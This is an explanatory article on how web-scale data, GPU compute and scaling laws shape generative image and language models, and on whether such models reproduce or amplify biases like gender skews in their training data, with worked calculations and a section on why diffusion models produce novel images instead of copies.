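# Training-data scale, GPUs and the amplification of bias in generative image and text models

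## How image and text generators learn, and what bias amplification means

Generative models are programs that produce new pictures, text or other material resembling a collection of examples. An image generator turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. A language model continues a piece of text or answers a question. Both are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers. Small research models have millions of these numbers, and the largest current models have trillions. Training changes the numbers a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on the examples. Developers run the training on GPUs, processors that do many multiplications at once. Fitted formulas called scaling laws predict how far the error falls as data, network size and computing power grow.

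The training examples come mostly from the web. Some groups of people appear in them more often than others, or appear mainly in certain roles. Bias here means a systematic skew of this kind, either in the data or in a model's output. Models can, unsurprisingly, reproduce the skew in their data. Researchers have also measured outputs that are more skewed than the data, which they call bias amplification.

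Suppose that a training set contains many pictures captioned "lawyer", 70% of which show men. A user then asks the finished model for 100 pictures of a lawyer. Men might appear in 60, 70 or 85 of them, but the mathematics of training leads us to expect 70.

### Where the examples come from

A web-scale dataset holds hundreds of millions of items or more, collected automatically from the web. For text, the usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has archived public web pages since 2008. Its October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the whole collection at over 300 billion. Developers rarely use it raw, because it is full of duplicates, leftover page code, hate speech and pornography, but what remains after filtering is still very large. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a mid-sized language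 model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web crawls, code, PDF documents and machine-made text.

An image generator needs pictures with descriptions. Web pages supply these through alt-text, a short description that a page's author can add in case the picture cannot appear. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes the best-known open collection of such pairs. Its builders searched Common Crawl's pages for images with alt-text, downloaded them, and discarded texts under five characters and image files under five kilobytes. That left about 50 billion pairs, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024). Many web authors write alt-text carelessly or for other purposes, so in a large share of the pairs the text did not match the image. The builders therefore automatically scored how well each pair matched and kept the best 5.85 billion.

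The scoring tool was CLIP, a family of models that measure how well a picture and a text fit together. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They collected 400 million image-text pairs and trained two networks together. One turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Each training step used 32,768 pairs, which allows over a billion picture-text combinations. The training pushed the vectors of the true pairs together and those of all the false combinations apart. After training, the similarity between a picture's vector and a text's vector is the pair's score. The LAION builders removed every English pair that scored below 0.28.

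CLIP's text encoder can also process an image generator's prompts, so the same family of models can influence both which pictures enter the training set and how the generator interprets the word "lawyer".

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model is an image generator whose training consists of removing noise from pictures. The idea dates from 2015, but it was Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who showed that it could produce images of high quality. Their procedure starts by spoiling pictures on purpose. Noise here means an independent random number for every colour value in the picture, and it comes in 1,000 levels of strength:

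noisy picture = √a × original picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The quantity *a* is close to 1 at the first level, where the picture looks almost unchanged, and close to 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the original remains.

In each training step, the program takes a picture from the training set, picks a noise level at random, draws fresh noise and mixes it into the picture by the formula. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level, and returns an estimate of the noise. Because the program generated the noise, it can compare the estimate with the actual noise. The error is the squared difference between them, and the program shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. It repeats this step a very large number of times. *Diffusion Models for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the end product as a black box that takes a noisy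 image and a noise level and returns a prediction of the noise.

To generate a picture, the program works in the opposite direction, starting from pure noise. In each round, it uses the network to estimate the noise, subtracts part of that estimate, adds back a small amount of new noise and moves down one noise level. A picture remains after 1,000 rounds. The broad layout appears before the details. A different random start gives a different picture, which is why the same prompt can yield both male and female lawyers. Later methods need far fewer rounds, sometimes as few as 20.

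Current systems add two parts to this core. One saves computing by compressing pictures before denoising and expanding them afterwards. The other, the text encoder, is a network that converts the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network receives along with the noisy picture. During training, those vectors come from the picture's caption, so the denoising network learns which pictures go with which words. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, find the same arrangement in flow-matching models, a newer relative of diffusion models, and argue that bias can enter at the same places in both.

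Developers usually take a pretrained text encoder and leave it unchanged. Early systems used CLIP; later ones added T5, a Google language model with about 11 billion parameters, and some now use full-scale large language models. Developers moved to larger encoders on the assumption that a richer representation of the prompt gives a better image. Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*. They replaced the vector for each word in a prompt with the average of the vectors that the encoder produces for that word at the same position in unrelated sentences. The average keeps the word's meaning and position but contains nothing about the neighbouring words. Three diffusion models generated images from these reduced vectors, and an automated judge rated them about as highly as ordinary ones, even for prompts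 where word order matters, such as "a white box on a black box". The image network therefore works out much of how the words relate to each other.

Smith and colleagues call the text encoder the first entry point for bias because, if it ties "doctor" mainly to men, it narrows the range of pictures before image generation starts. The experiment by Spingarn and colleagues does not rule this out, since an average over many sentences about doctors would still contain whatever those sentences share. But a skewed encoder does not by itself push the count of male lawyers above 70. The image network learns which pictures accompany the encoder's vector for "lawyer" in the training set. If it learned this perfectly, it would reproduce the training set's proportions regardless of the vector's associations.

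### How a language model writes

A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text. Given "The lawyer opened", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: perhaps a high one to "the", a lower one to "his" or "her", and a tiny one to "seventeen". Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, gives the general form, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

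p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The training text supplies the right answer at each position, which is the token that actually comes next. The error, known as log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. It is zero if the probability was 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats.

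The lawyer example applies here too. If 70 of every 100 training sentences that begin "The lawyer opened his" or "The lawyer opened her" use "his", we can compare that 70% with how often the model writes "his" rather than "her" after "The lawyer opened".

### Why a perfect learner would copy the skew

Log loss answers that question with a short calculation. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to "his", with the remainder going to "her". In 70 cases out of 100 the loss is −log *q*, and in 30 it is −log(1 − *q*), so the average is

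L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/*q* = 0.3/(1 − *q*), so *q* = 0.7. The average loss there, using natural logarithms, is 0.611. Training penalises departures from 0.7 in either direction. The average loss would be 0.693 for a model that gave the two pronouns equal probability, and 0.683 for one that exaggerated the skew to 85 per cent. For a model that always predicted "his", the loss would be infinite at the first "her".

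The same holds for whole distributions. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes training any generative model as trying to reduce a measure of the gap between the distributions of the data and the model's outputs. For language models the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the model's average log loss minus the lowest that any model could reach. It becomes infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something that occurs in the data, so a model that drops a minority altogether gets the worst possible score.

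In theory, diffusion models also reproduce the proportions in their training data, though the reason is less obvious. A heavily noised picture of a lawyer could have come from any of thousands of originals, some of men and some of women. The estimate with the smallest squared error is an average of those originals, weighted by how common each one is and how well it fits the noisy picture. Pictures of men therefore influence the estimate exactly as much as their share warrants. If the estimates were exact and the steps small enough, denoising would pass back through the same distributions that noising created and end at that of the training data, in which 70 per cent of the lawyers are men.

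Ho and colleagues simplified the error measure by dropping the weights that a strict likelihood calculation attaches to the different noise levels, because the pictures looked better without them. This does not change the best possible estimate at each level, so the target remains 70, but it does affect which noise levels an imperfect network handles well.

Real networks are not perfect learners, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a reason to expect them to come close on simple proportions. If a model puts 70 per cent of its probability on its most likely answer to a certain kind of question, but is right only 60 per cent of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers. Training should make such an easy correction. The Apple researchers asked models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters the same questions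 many times and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. The two figures matched well for models that had only learned to predict text and that replied in a word or a sentence. They no longer matched reliably after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, or when the models wrote out their reasoning first. Both the argument and the tests concern questions with a correct answer, so they support the case for faithful copying of gender proportions only indirectly.

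Small errors are known to build up when a language model generates long texts, because in training it always continues real text but in use it continues its own. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) discusses earlier work in which this made generated text more random as it grew longer. The text departed from the data by becoming more scattered rather than by favouring the majority.

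Exaggerating a skew in the data raises the training error, as the calculation for "his" and "her" shows, so Smith and colleagues misdescribe the objective when they write that the image network often exaggerates skews in order to minimise that error. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, take the more defensible view that a model trained to fit its data should copy a bias, and that amplification is the puzzling result. If a model returns 85 male lawyers, something other than ideal training must have caused the extra 15. The training data may have differed from the data that someone counted, the network may have learned imperfectly, the settings at generation may have favoured common cases, or later training on human ratings may have shifted the output.

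### Three kinds of bias, and a definition of amplification

The lawyer example illustrates unequal representation, a kind of bias in which one gender appears more often than the other when the prompt mentions no gender. It is measured by counting how often each gender appears.

Stereotyped association is a model's tendency to link a group with particular roles or behaviors. In a 2023 audit of image generators, which Smith and colleagues cite, the prompt "a person stealing" produced images of people with dark skin, although it did not mention race. A model that showed equal numbers of men and women would still have this bias if it always showed the men as surgeons and the women as nurses.

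The remaining kind is worse quality for some groups. Smith and colleagues give the example of a generator that drew people with white torsos and black limbs. They also suggest that the compression step may discard details of skin tone or facial structure that are rare in the training data, which the later stages cannot restore. A more general reason is that training error is averaged over all examples. A perfect learner would draw every group equally well, but if a group supplies only one picture in a thousand, an imperfect network can draw it badly with very little effect on the average.

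Any of these can be present in the data, in the outputs, or in both. **Bias amplification is a skew that is larger in a model's outputs than in a stated baseline, normally the training data.** In the lawyer example, where 70% of the training pictures show men, 85 men in 100 generated pictures would be amplification, 70 would match the data, and 60 would be a reduction. Roos and colleagues make the same comparison by measuring the share of pictures that follow a given correlation (such as male surgeons and female nurses), once in the dataset and once in the model's outputs. A single batch of 100 pictures gives only a rough estimate, because even a model that matched the data exactly would produce between about 61 and 79 men in most batches by chance.

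Whether a model amplifies bias depends on the stated baseline. Suppose that 60 per cent of lawyers in some country are men, but 70 per cent of the lawyers in a model's training data are. If 70 per cent of the lawyers it generates are men, the model exaggerates the skew in the profession, matches its training data, and falls short of an equal split. Roos and colleagues point out that studies which compare outputs with labour statistics cannot show whether the model enlarged a skew in its training data or only reproduced it. Comparing outputs with the training data has difficulties too. Smith and colleagues cite a finding by Seshadri and colleagues (2024) that the prompt "engineer" produced about 10 per cent women, against 25 per cent in the training pictures. Much of the apparent amplification that Seshadri and colleagues measured disappeared once they allowed for the difference between the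 long, detailed captions in the training data and the short prompts in the test.

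## How data and GPUs are turned into capability

The 70% in the lawyer example is the share that happened to be on the web. Developers take data from the web without selecting each example by hand because a network trained with a lot of computing power can learn from far more examples than people could select.

### Why GPUs suit the arithmetic

A neural network consists of layers, and most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer receives a vector of 4,096 numbers. To produce one output number, it multiplies each input by a separate parameter and adds the results. Every other output number uses the same inputs with its own parameters. A layer with 4,096 outputs therefore has 4,096 × 4,096 parameters, about 17 million, arranged in a square table called a matrix.

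In a matrix multiplication, no output number depends on any other, so a processor can calculate them all at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few dozen cores, each designed to carry out varied instructions quickly, one after another. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units, plus circuits that multiply small blocks of two matrices in a single operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training GPU, can do almost 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

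A GPU fetches numbers from memory more slowly than it does arithmetic on them. The H100 reads about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from its main memory and can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Applying a matrix to a single vector requires only about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units would be idle most of the time. To keep them busy, the GPU can apply the matrix to several thousand vectors together, fetching each parameter once and using it thousands of times.

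Training provides those thousands of vectors, because the whole text is available from the start and the network can process every position in it at once. Older language models called LSTMs could not do this, since they had to finish processing one token before starting the next. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, removed that constraint, and nearly all language models and most new image generators now use it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) suggests that newer vision models may be more efficient partly because they too rely heavily on matrix multiplication and other work that GPUs can do in parallel.

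### Splitting one training run across many GPUs

In data parallelism, the simplest arrangement, every GPU holds a complete copy of the network. At each step, the program divides a batch of examples among the GPUs, and each GPU calculates how the parameters should change to reduce the error on its share. The GPUs then average their results, and every copy of the network makes the same change. Apart from rounding, this average is what a single GPU would have calculated from the whole batch. Adding GPUs in this way does not change the 70% figure, because the network learns from the same examples and just finishes sooner.

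Large networks do not fit on one GPU. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, the direction in which it should change and some running averages. A network with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 gigabytes, while a standard H100 has 80. Developers therefore divide the network as well. They can store a slice of the parameters on each GPU and fetch the rest when needed, or cut a matrix into blocks that several GPUs multiply in parallel. They can also put the early layers on one group of GPUs and the later layers on another, and pass the examples from one group to the next. Large runs usually combine several of these methods. All of them add communication, and GPUs lose time waiting for one another, so a well-run project might get 40% of the hardware's theoretical speed.

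### How much computing a run needs

A simple rule gives the total number of operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about four more operations per parameter, two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate the change in the parameter.

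Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's maximum, this run takes 2.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 58,000 GPU-hours. One GPU would need more than six years, and a thousand would need about two and a half days if each kept up the same speed. With batches of 4 million tokens, the thousand-GPU run would have 500,000 steps of 0.42 seconds each.

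The rule ignores some of the computation a transformer does when it compares tokens with each other, which matters mainly for long texts. It also needs adjusting to count only the active parameters in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token.

The rule also roughly applies to image generators, which process small patches of a picture instead of words. A typical system compresses a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to a grid of 128 by 128 and cuts the grid into patches of two by two, which gives 4,096 tokens. For a network with 6 billion parameters, one training pass over one picture takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, or a little over a third of a second on the GPU above.

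### Scaling laws

Developers want to know what they will get for a given amount of computing before they pay for it. They train a series of small models, measure the error of each and fit a curve, which usually has the form of a power law:

error = *a* × *x*^(−*c*) + floor

Here *x* is the quantity the developer increases, which can be parameters, tokens or compute. The constant *a* sets the size of the avoidable error, and the exponent *c* sets how fast it shrinks as *x* grows. If *c* is 0.3, increasing *x* tenfold cuts the avoidable error in half, and another tenfold increase halves it again. The floor is the error that would remain however large *x* became.

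The floor exists because the data are partly unpredictable. For the choice between "his" and "her", it is the 0.611 calculated earlier. A falling training error means that the model is getting closer to the proportions in its data on average, across every token in the text. A model that gave "his" a probability of 85% would add only 0.072 to the error at the few positions where that choice arises. This is far too little to show in the total, so scaling laws give very little information about any particular skew.

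### Dividing the budget between model and data

By the rule above, doubling the number of tokens for a fixed amount of compute means halving the number of parameters. Two teams gave different advice on how to balance them. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger network. By their formula, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text.

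Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. DeepMind's earlier Gopher had used a similar amount of compute for 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly all of the tests, and its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a standard rule of thumb.

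*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers later traced the disagreement to details of the OpenAI experiments. The OpenAI models were small, and the team did not count the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, which make up a large share of a small model. It also used the same warm-up period, in which the training steps gradually grow, for models of every size. The two recipes perform about equally well within the range that OpenAI tested, and the wrong one falls behind only at larger scales.

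Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula has separate terms for the model and the data, with *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

For the example with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, this gives 1.69 + 0.18 + 0.15, or about 2.02. The constants are specific to DeepMind's data and training methods, so the result is only an illustration for any other model.

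Image generators show a similar dependence on compute. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2023) used a transformer in place of the network that most diffusion models then used. Peebles and Xie trained 12 versions on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, combining four network sizes with three patch sizes. Smaller patches mean more tokens per picture, so the network does more computation with almost the same number of parameters. The versions were scored with FID, which measures the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. Versions that used more operations per picture tended to score better, with a correlation of −0.93 between operations and FID. The number of parameters alone predicted the score poorly, since a network of a given size improved markedly when the patches were smaller.

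### Why more GPUs led developers to the web

In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the data term does not shrink when the model grows. With 2 trillion tokens, it stays at 0.15 even for an infinitely large model. A developer who buys more GPUs but keeps the same dataset therefore gets less and less for the money. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, goes into data, the amount of text must double every year.

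In practice, developers want even more text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model would need only 140 billion tokens, and the example above uses 14 times that number. Developers go further because the Chinchilla recipe minimises only the computing needed to train a model, not the computing needed to run it afterwards. The computing needed for each answer grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text.

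In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that further repetition helped less and less.

Hand-made datasets could not meet this demand. The version of ImageNet that researchers usually train on has about 1.28 million pictures, which paid workers sorted into 1,000 categories. CLIP used 400 million image-text pairs, LAION-5B has 5.85 billion, and a Google team used 100 billion in 2025. One person working day and night, at five seconds per pair, would need more than 900 years to check LAION-5B. At this scale developers have to rely on automatic filters. The share of men among the lawyers is therefore a by-product of what people have put online and what the filters let through.

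### What current models cost to train

Developers of open models publish some of these figures, though not always the same ones. According to the technical report for Alibaba's *Z-Image* (2025), an image generator with 6 billion parameters, training took a total of 314,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, five times as many as in the worked example. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $630,000. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image* (2025) has 20 billion parameters and was trained on billions of image-text pairs. Black Forest Labs, a German company, announced its 32-billion-parameter FLUX.2 in November 2025 without giving the dataset size or GPU-hours.

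Token counts are better known for language models. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 (2025), a small model with 3 billion parameters, on about 11 trillion tokens, using 384 H100s for 24 days, or about 221,000 GPU-hours. By the compute rule, each GPU did about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, well below the 4 × 10¹⁴ assumed above. The largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series (2025) has 22 billion active parameters, and Alibaba trained the series on 36 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as JoyAI-LLM Flash.

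An older model, V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, allows a check of the rule at larger scale. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million H800 GPU-hours. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model only learns to predict text. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With the smaller number, the rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3.4 × 10¹⁴ per GPU per second.

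The companies behind the strongest closed models rarely disclose such details. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports one exception. Anthropic says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That many operations is 30 times the figure for DeepSeek-V3 and would take about 69 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed in the worked example. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic said only "most", so its largest models could have used more.

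### Compute against better algorithms

The Claude figure was lower than many outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 OpenAI work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes it to better algorithms. The term here covers improvements in network design, training methods and often the choice of data.

Researchers measure such improvements by the compute they save. A method counts as twice as efficient if it reaches the same score with half the operations. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. At the historical pace of Moore's law, hardware would have become 11 times as efficient over the same period. But the result depends heavily on the target score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* calculates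 that an easier or harder target could change the estimated pace by about a factor of ten.

For language models, the best-known estimate is a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce it piece by piece. They removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. The move from LSTMs to transformers had a much larger effect, which grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

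By extrapolating these curves, the team accounted for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. The switch to transformers supplied a factor of 352 and the Chinchilla recipe 3.7, which together make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The team's largest networks had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large models depend on the curves continuing as fitted. An earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found almost no change in the scaling exponents across published models. Gundlach and colleagues have stronger evidence on this point because they trained both kinds of network under matched conditions, while the earlier study inferred the effect from models that differed in many other ways.

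If they are right, many of the gains from better algorithms are available only to those with enough GPUs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design might save about 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise notes that a leap in algorithms would not bring arbitrarily large advances until developers had the compute to use it.

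*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent estimate that covers a wider range of abilities, combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Its statistical model gives each AI model one number for capability and each test one number for difficulty, and predicts a score from the gap between the two. The capability of the strongest models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The researchers estimated from these data that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, faster than the 4.1-fold growth in compute.

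That comparison favours algorithms, but the sixfold figure is a residual. Researchers usually calculate such figures by crediting algorithms with all the improvement that compute does not explain, so better or more carefully filtered data would raise the figure too.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a more direct measurement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the error of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The error is the log loss described earlier, calculated on computer code that OpenAI had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and later models have gone below 0.8, according to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

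Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 data points for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. The error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable error shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, so the yearly drop should get smaller, not larger. Either OpenAI's compute grew much faster than before, or its methods improved, or both.

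The LessWrong user gw argues for both in *gw's Shortform* (2026). On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem in 2026, applied the research accumulated in that time all at once and put unused computing capacity to work. This explanation fits the timing and would make the jump a one-off correction. Mowshowitz (2026) raises some doubts about the measurement in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's newer models divide text into tokens differently, which can change the score, and the company says its test set is small. These problems alone are unlikely to explain a sevenfold change in slope, but 13 data points from one company are not enough to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms.

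Pretraining error also misses the capability that models gain in the second stage of training, when they learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Mowshowitz observes that, in OpenAI's figures, pretraining error changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training.

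These results make it likely that better methods have recently improved language models more than additional computing in the final training run has. GPUs remain important because finding better methods also takes computing. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. In that model, doubling research compute speeds up progress by 37% with the same researchers.

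Better methods do not necessarily reduce the need for data. A method that makes each operation six times as effective works much like a sixfold increase in compute, so under the Chinchilla recipe a model would need about 2.4 times as many tokens. A method that lets the model learn more from each example would be an exception.

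## Why trained models produce new work instead of copies

A diffusion model that reached the exact minimum of its training error on a fixed collection of pictures would generate only copies of those pictures. The networks people use mostly generate new pictures, so they must miss that minimum in a way that still produces sensible ones.

### The best possible denoiser

Call the training pictures x₁ to xₙ, and let *y* be a noisy picture at noise level *a*. Estimating the noise in *y* amounts to estimating the original picture, because the mixing formula gives one from the other. The best estimate is the weighted average described earlier:

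estimate(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

wᵢ = exp(−|y − √a xᵢ|² / 2(1 − a)) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all n pictures)

Here |…|² is the sum of the squared differences over all colour values. Each weight is the probability that *y* started as that picture, so the weights add up to 1.

This example uses two single-pixel pictures, one black (−1) and one white (+1), and a noisy value of 0.3. The table shows the estimate at three noise levels.

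| *a* | Weight of white | Weight of black | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (mostly noise) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 (little noise) | 0.997 | 0.003 | 0.99 |

The best guess is a grey that occurs in neither picture when there is a lot of noise, but almost exactly the white picture when there is little. Each round of generation also moves the noisy value towards the best guess, which gives the nearest picture more weight in the next round. The process therefore ends at one of the training pictures.

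If the training set contains the white picture twice, the weight of white at *a* = 0.5 rises from 0.70 to 0.82, and two thirds of all runs end in white. The exact denoiser returns copies of its training data in their original proportions, including the 70% of lawyers who are men. A network that departs from the formula may still keep that proportion, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

### Mosaics of training patches

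Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, traced the departure from the formula above to the network's design. They studied convolutional networks, which calculate each pixel from a small window of surrounding pixels and use the same parameters at every position. Such a network cannot follow the formula because it never uses the whole image to calculate a pixel.

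Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best estimate available under these restrictions, which is again a weighted average, but of patches. For each pixel, the formula compares the surrounding window with every patch of that size in the training set, wherever it lies, and moves the pixel's value towards those at the centres of the best-matching patches. Distant pixels can be based on patches from different pictures, so the result is a mosaic.

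The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. The exact denoiser returns one or the other. With a window of three by three pixels, the local formula can return any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour in the window around it. Most of these patterns are irregular blotches of black and white, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture.

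The local formula needs no training, only a measurement of how wide a window the trained networks used at each noise level. Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and the networks the same starting noise and compared the small pictures they produced of digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces. The median r², which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96 depending on the network and the pictures. The formula even reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last rounds the window is less than about five pixels wide, so a leg can form in one part of the picture without any information about how many legs there are already.

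Most current image generators also use attention, which lets each part of an image depend on every other part. For one small network with attention, the local formula reached a median r² of 0.77, against 0.48 for the exact denoiser. The network often seemed to turn the formula's patchwork into one coherent object. Local patches therefore explain only part of what networks with attention do, and nobody has yet extended the theory to cover the rest.

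In this theory, the restrictions on the network produce novelty, even with only two training pictures. More data increases the variety of patches. The proportions in the generated pictures can also differ greatly from those in the training data. In the black and white example, half of the training pictures are entirely black, but hardly any of the generated ones are.

### Separate photographs, nearly the same faces

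Another experiment points to a larger role for data scale. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) removed duplicates from a collection of celebrity photographs and divided the rest into two sets with no picture in common. They trained one network on each set, then generated images from both networks starting from the same noise. They repeated this with sets of different sizes, from a single picture to 100,000.

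When trained on up to 100 photographs, each network returned near-copies from its own set, so the two results were unrelated. With 1,000, the results still resembled particular training pictures but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated almost the same face, which didn't resemble anything in either set. At that size, the networks also removed noise equally well from unfamiliar photographs and from those they had trained on.

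A face that both networks produce cannot depend on photographs that only one of them was trained on. It must come from what the two training sets have in common and from the design of the network. A large dataset helps because no single example in it matters much. For small pictures of faces, 100,000 examples were enough. That is far fewer than a web-scale dataset contains, but faces are also much more alike than pictures on the web.

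Two networks can agree because they share an error. Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for shared errors by training networks on artificial pictures for which they knew roughly what the ideal denoiser should do. The networks came close to that ideal but kept some patterns that suit photographs and that the ideal denoiser would have removed. More data does not correct this kind of error. If a network design tended to exaggerate common features, two networks of that design trained on separate sets of pictures of lawyers would agree with each other and both show too many men.

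### Why copying starts later in larger datasets

Many networks have enough parameters to store their training pictures but do not copy them. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that the length of training determines whether they do. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale celebrity faces of 32 by 32 pixels and tested them repeatedly during training. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

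For a network with 4 million parameters, the quality of the generated faces stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began much later, at about 300 steps per training picture, or roughly 300,000 steps with 1,024 pictures and about 10 million with 32,768. A developer who stops training after quality levels off but before copying begins gets good pictures that are not copies, and this interval widens as the dataset grows.

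The one-pixel example helps explain the delay. At *a* = 0.99, the exact estimate jumps from almost −1 to almost +1 as the noisy value moves from −0.03 to 0.03. With thousands of training pictures, the exact denoiser has jumps like this between all of them. Neural networks learn gradual changes before abrupt ones, so they first learn a smooth version that depends little on the particular pictures. They need far more training steps to fit the jumps, and more still when there are more pictures.

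Bonnaire and colleagues also tested whether larger datasets delay copying only because the network sees each picture less often. They used the entire training set at every step, so after a given number of steps the network had seen each picture the same number of times, whatever the size of the set. Copying still started later with larger sets.

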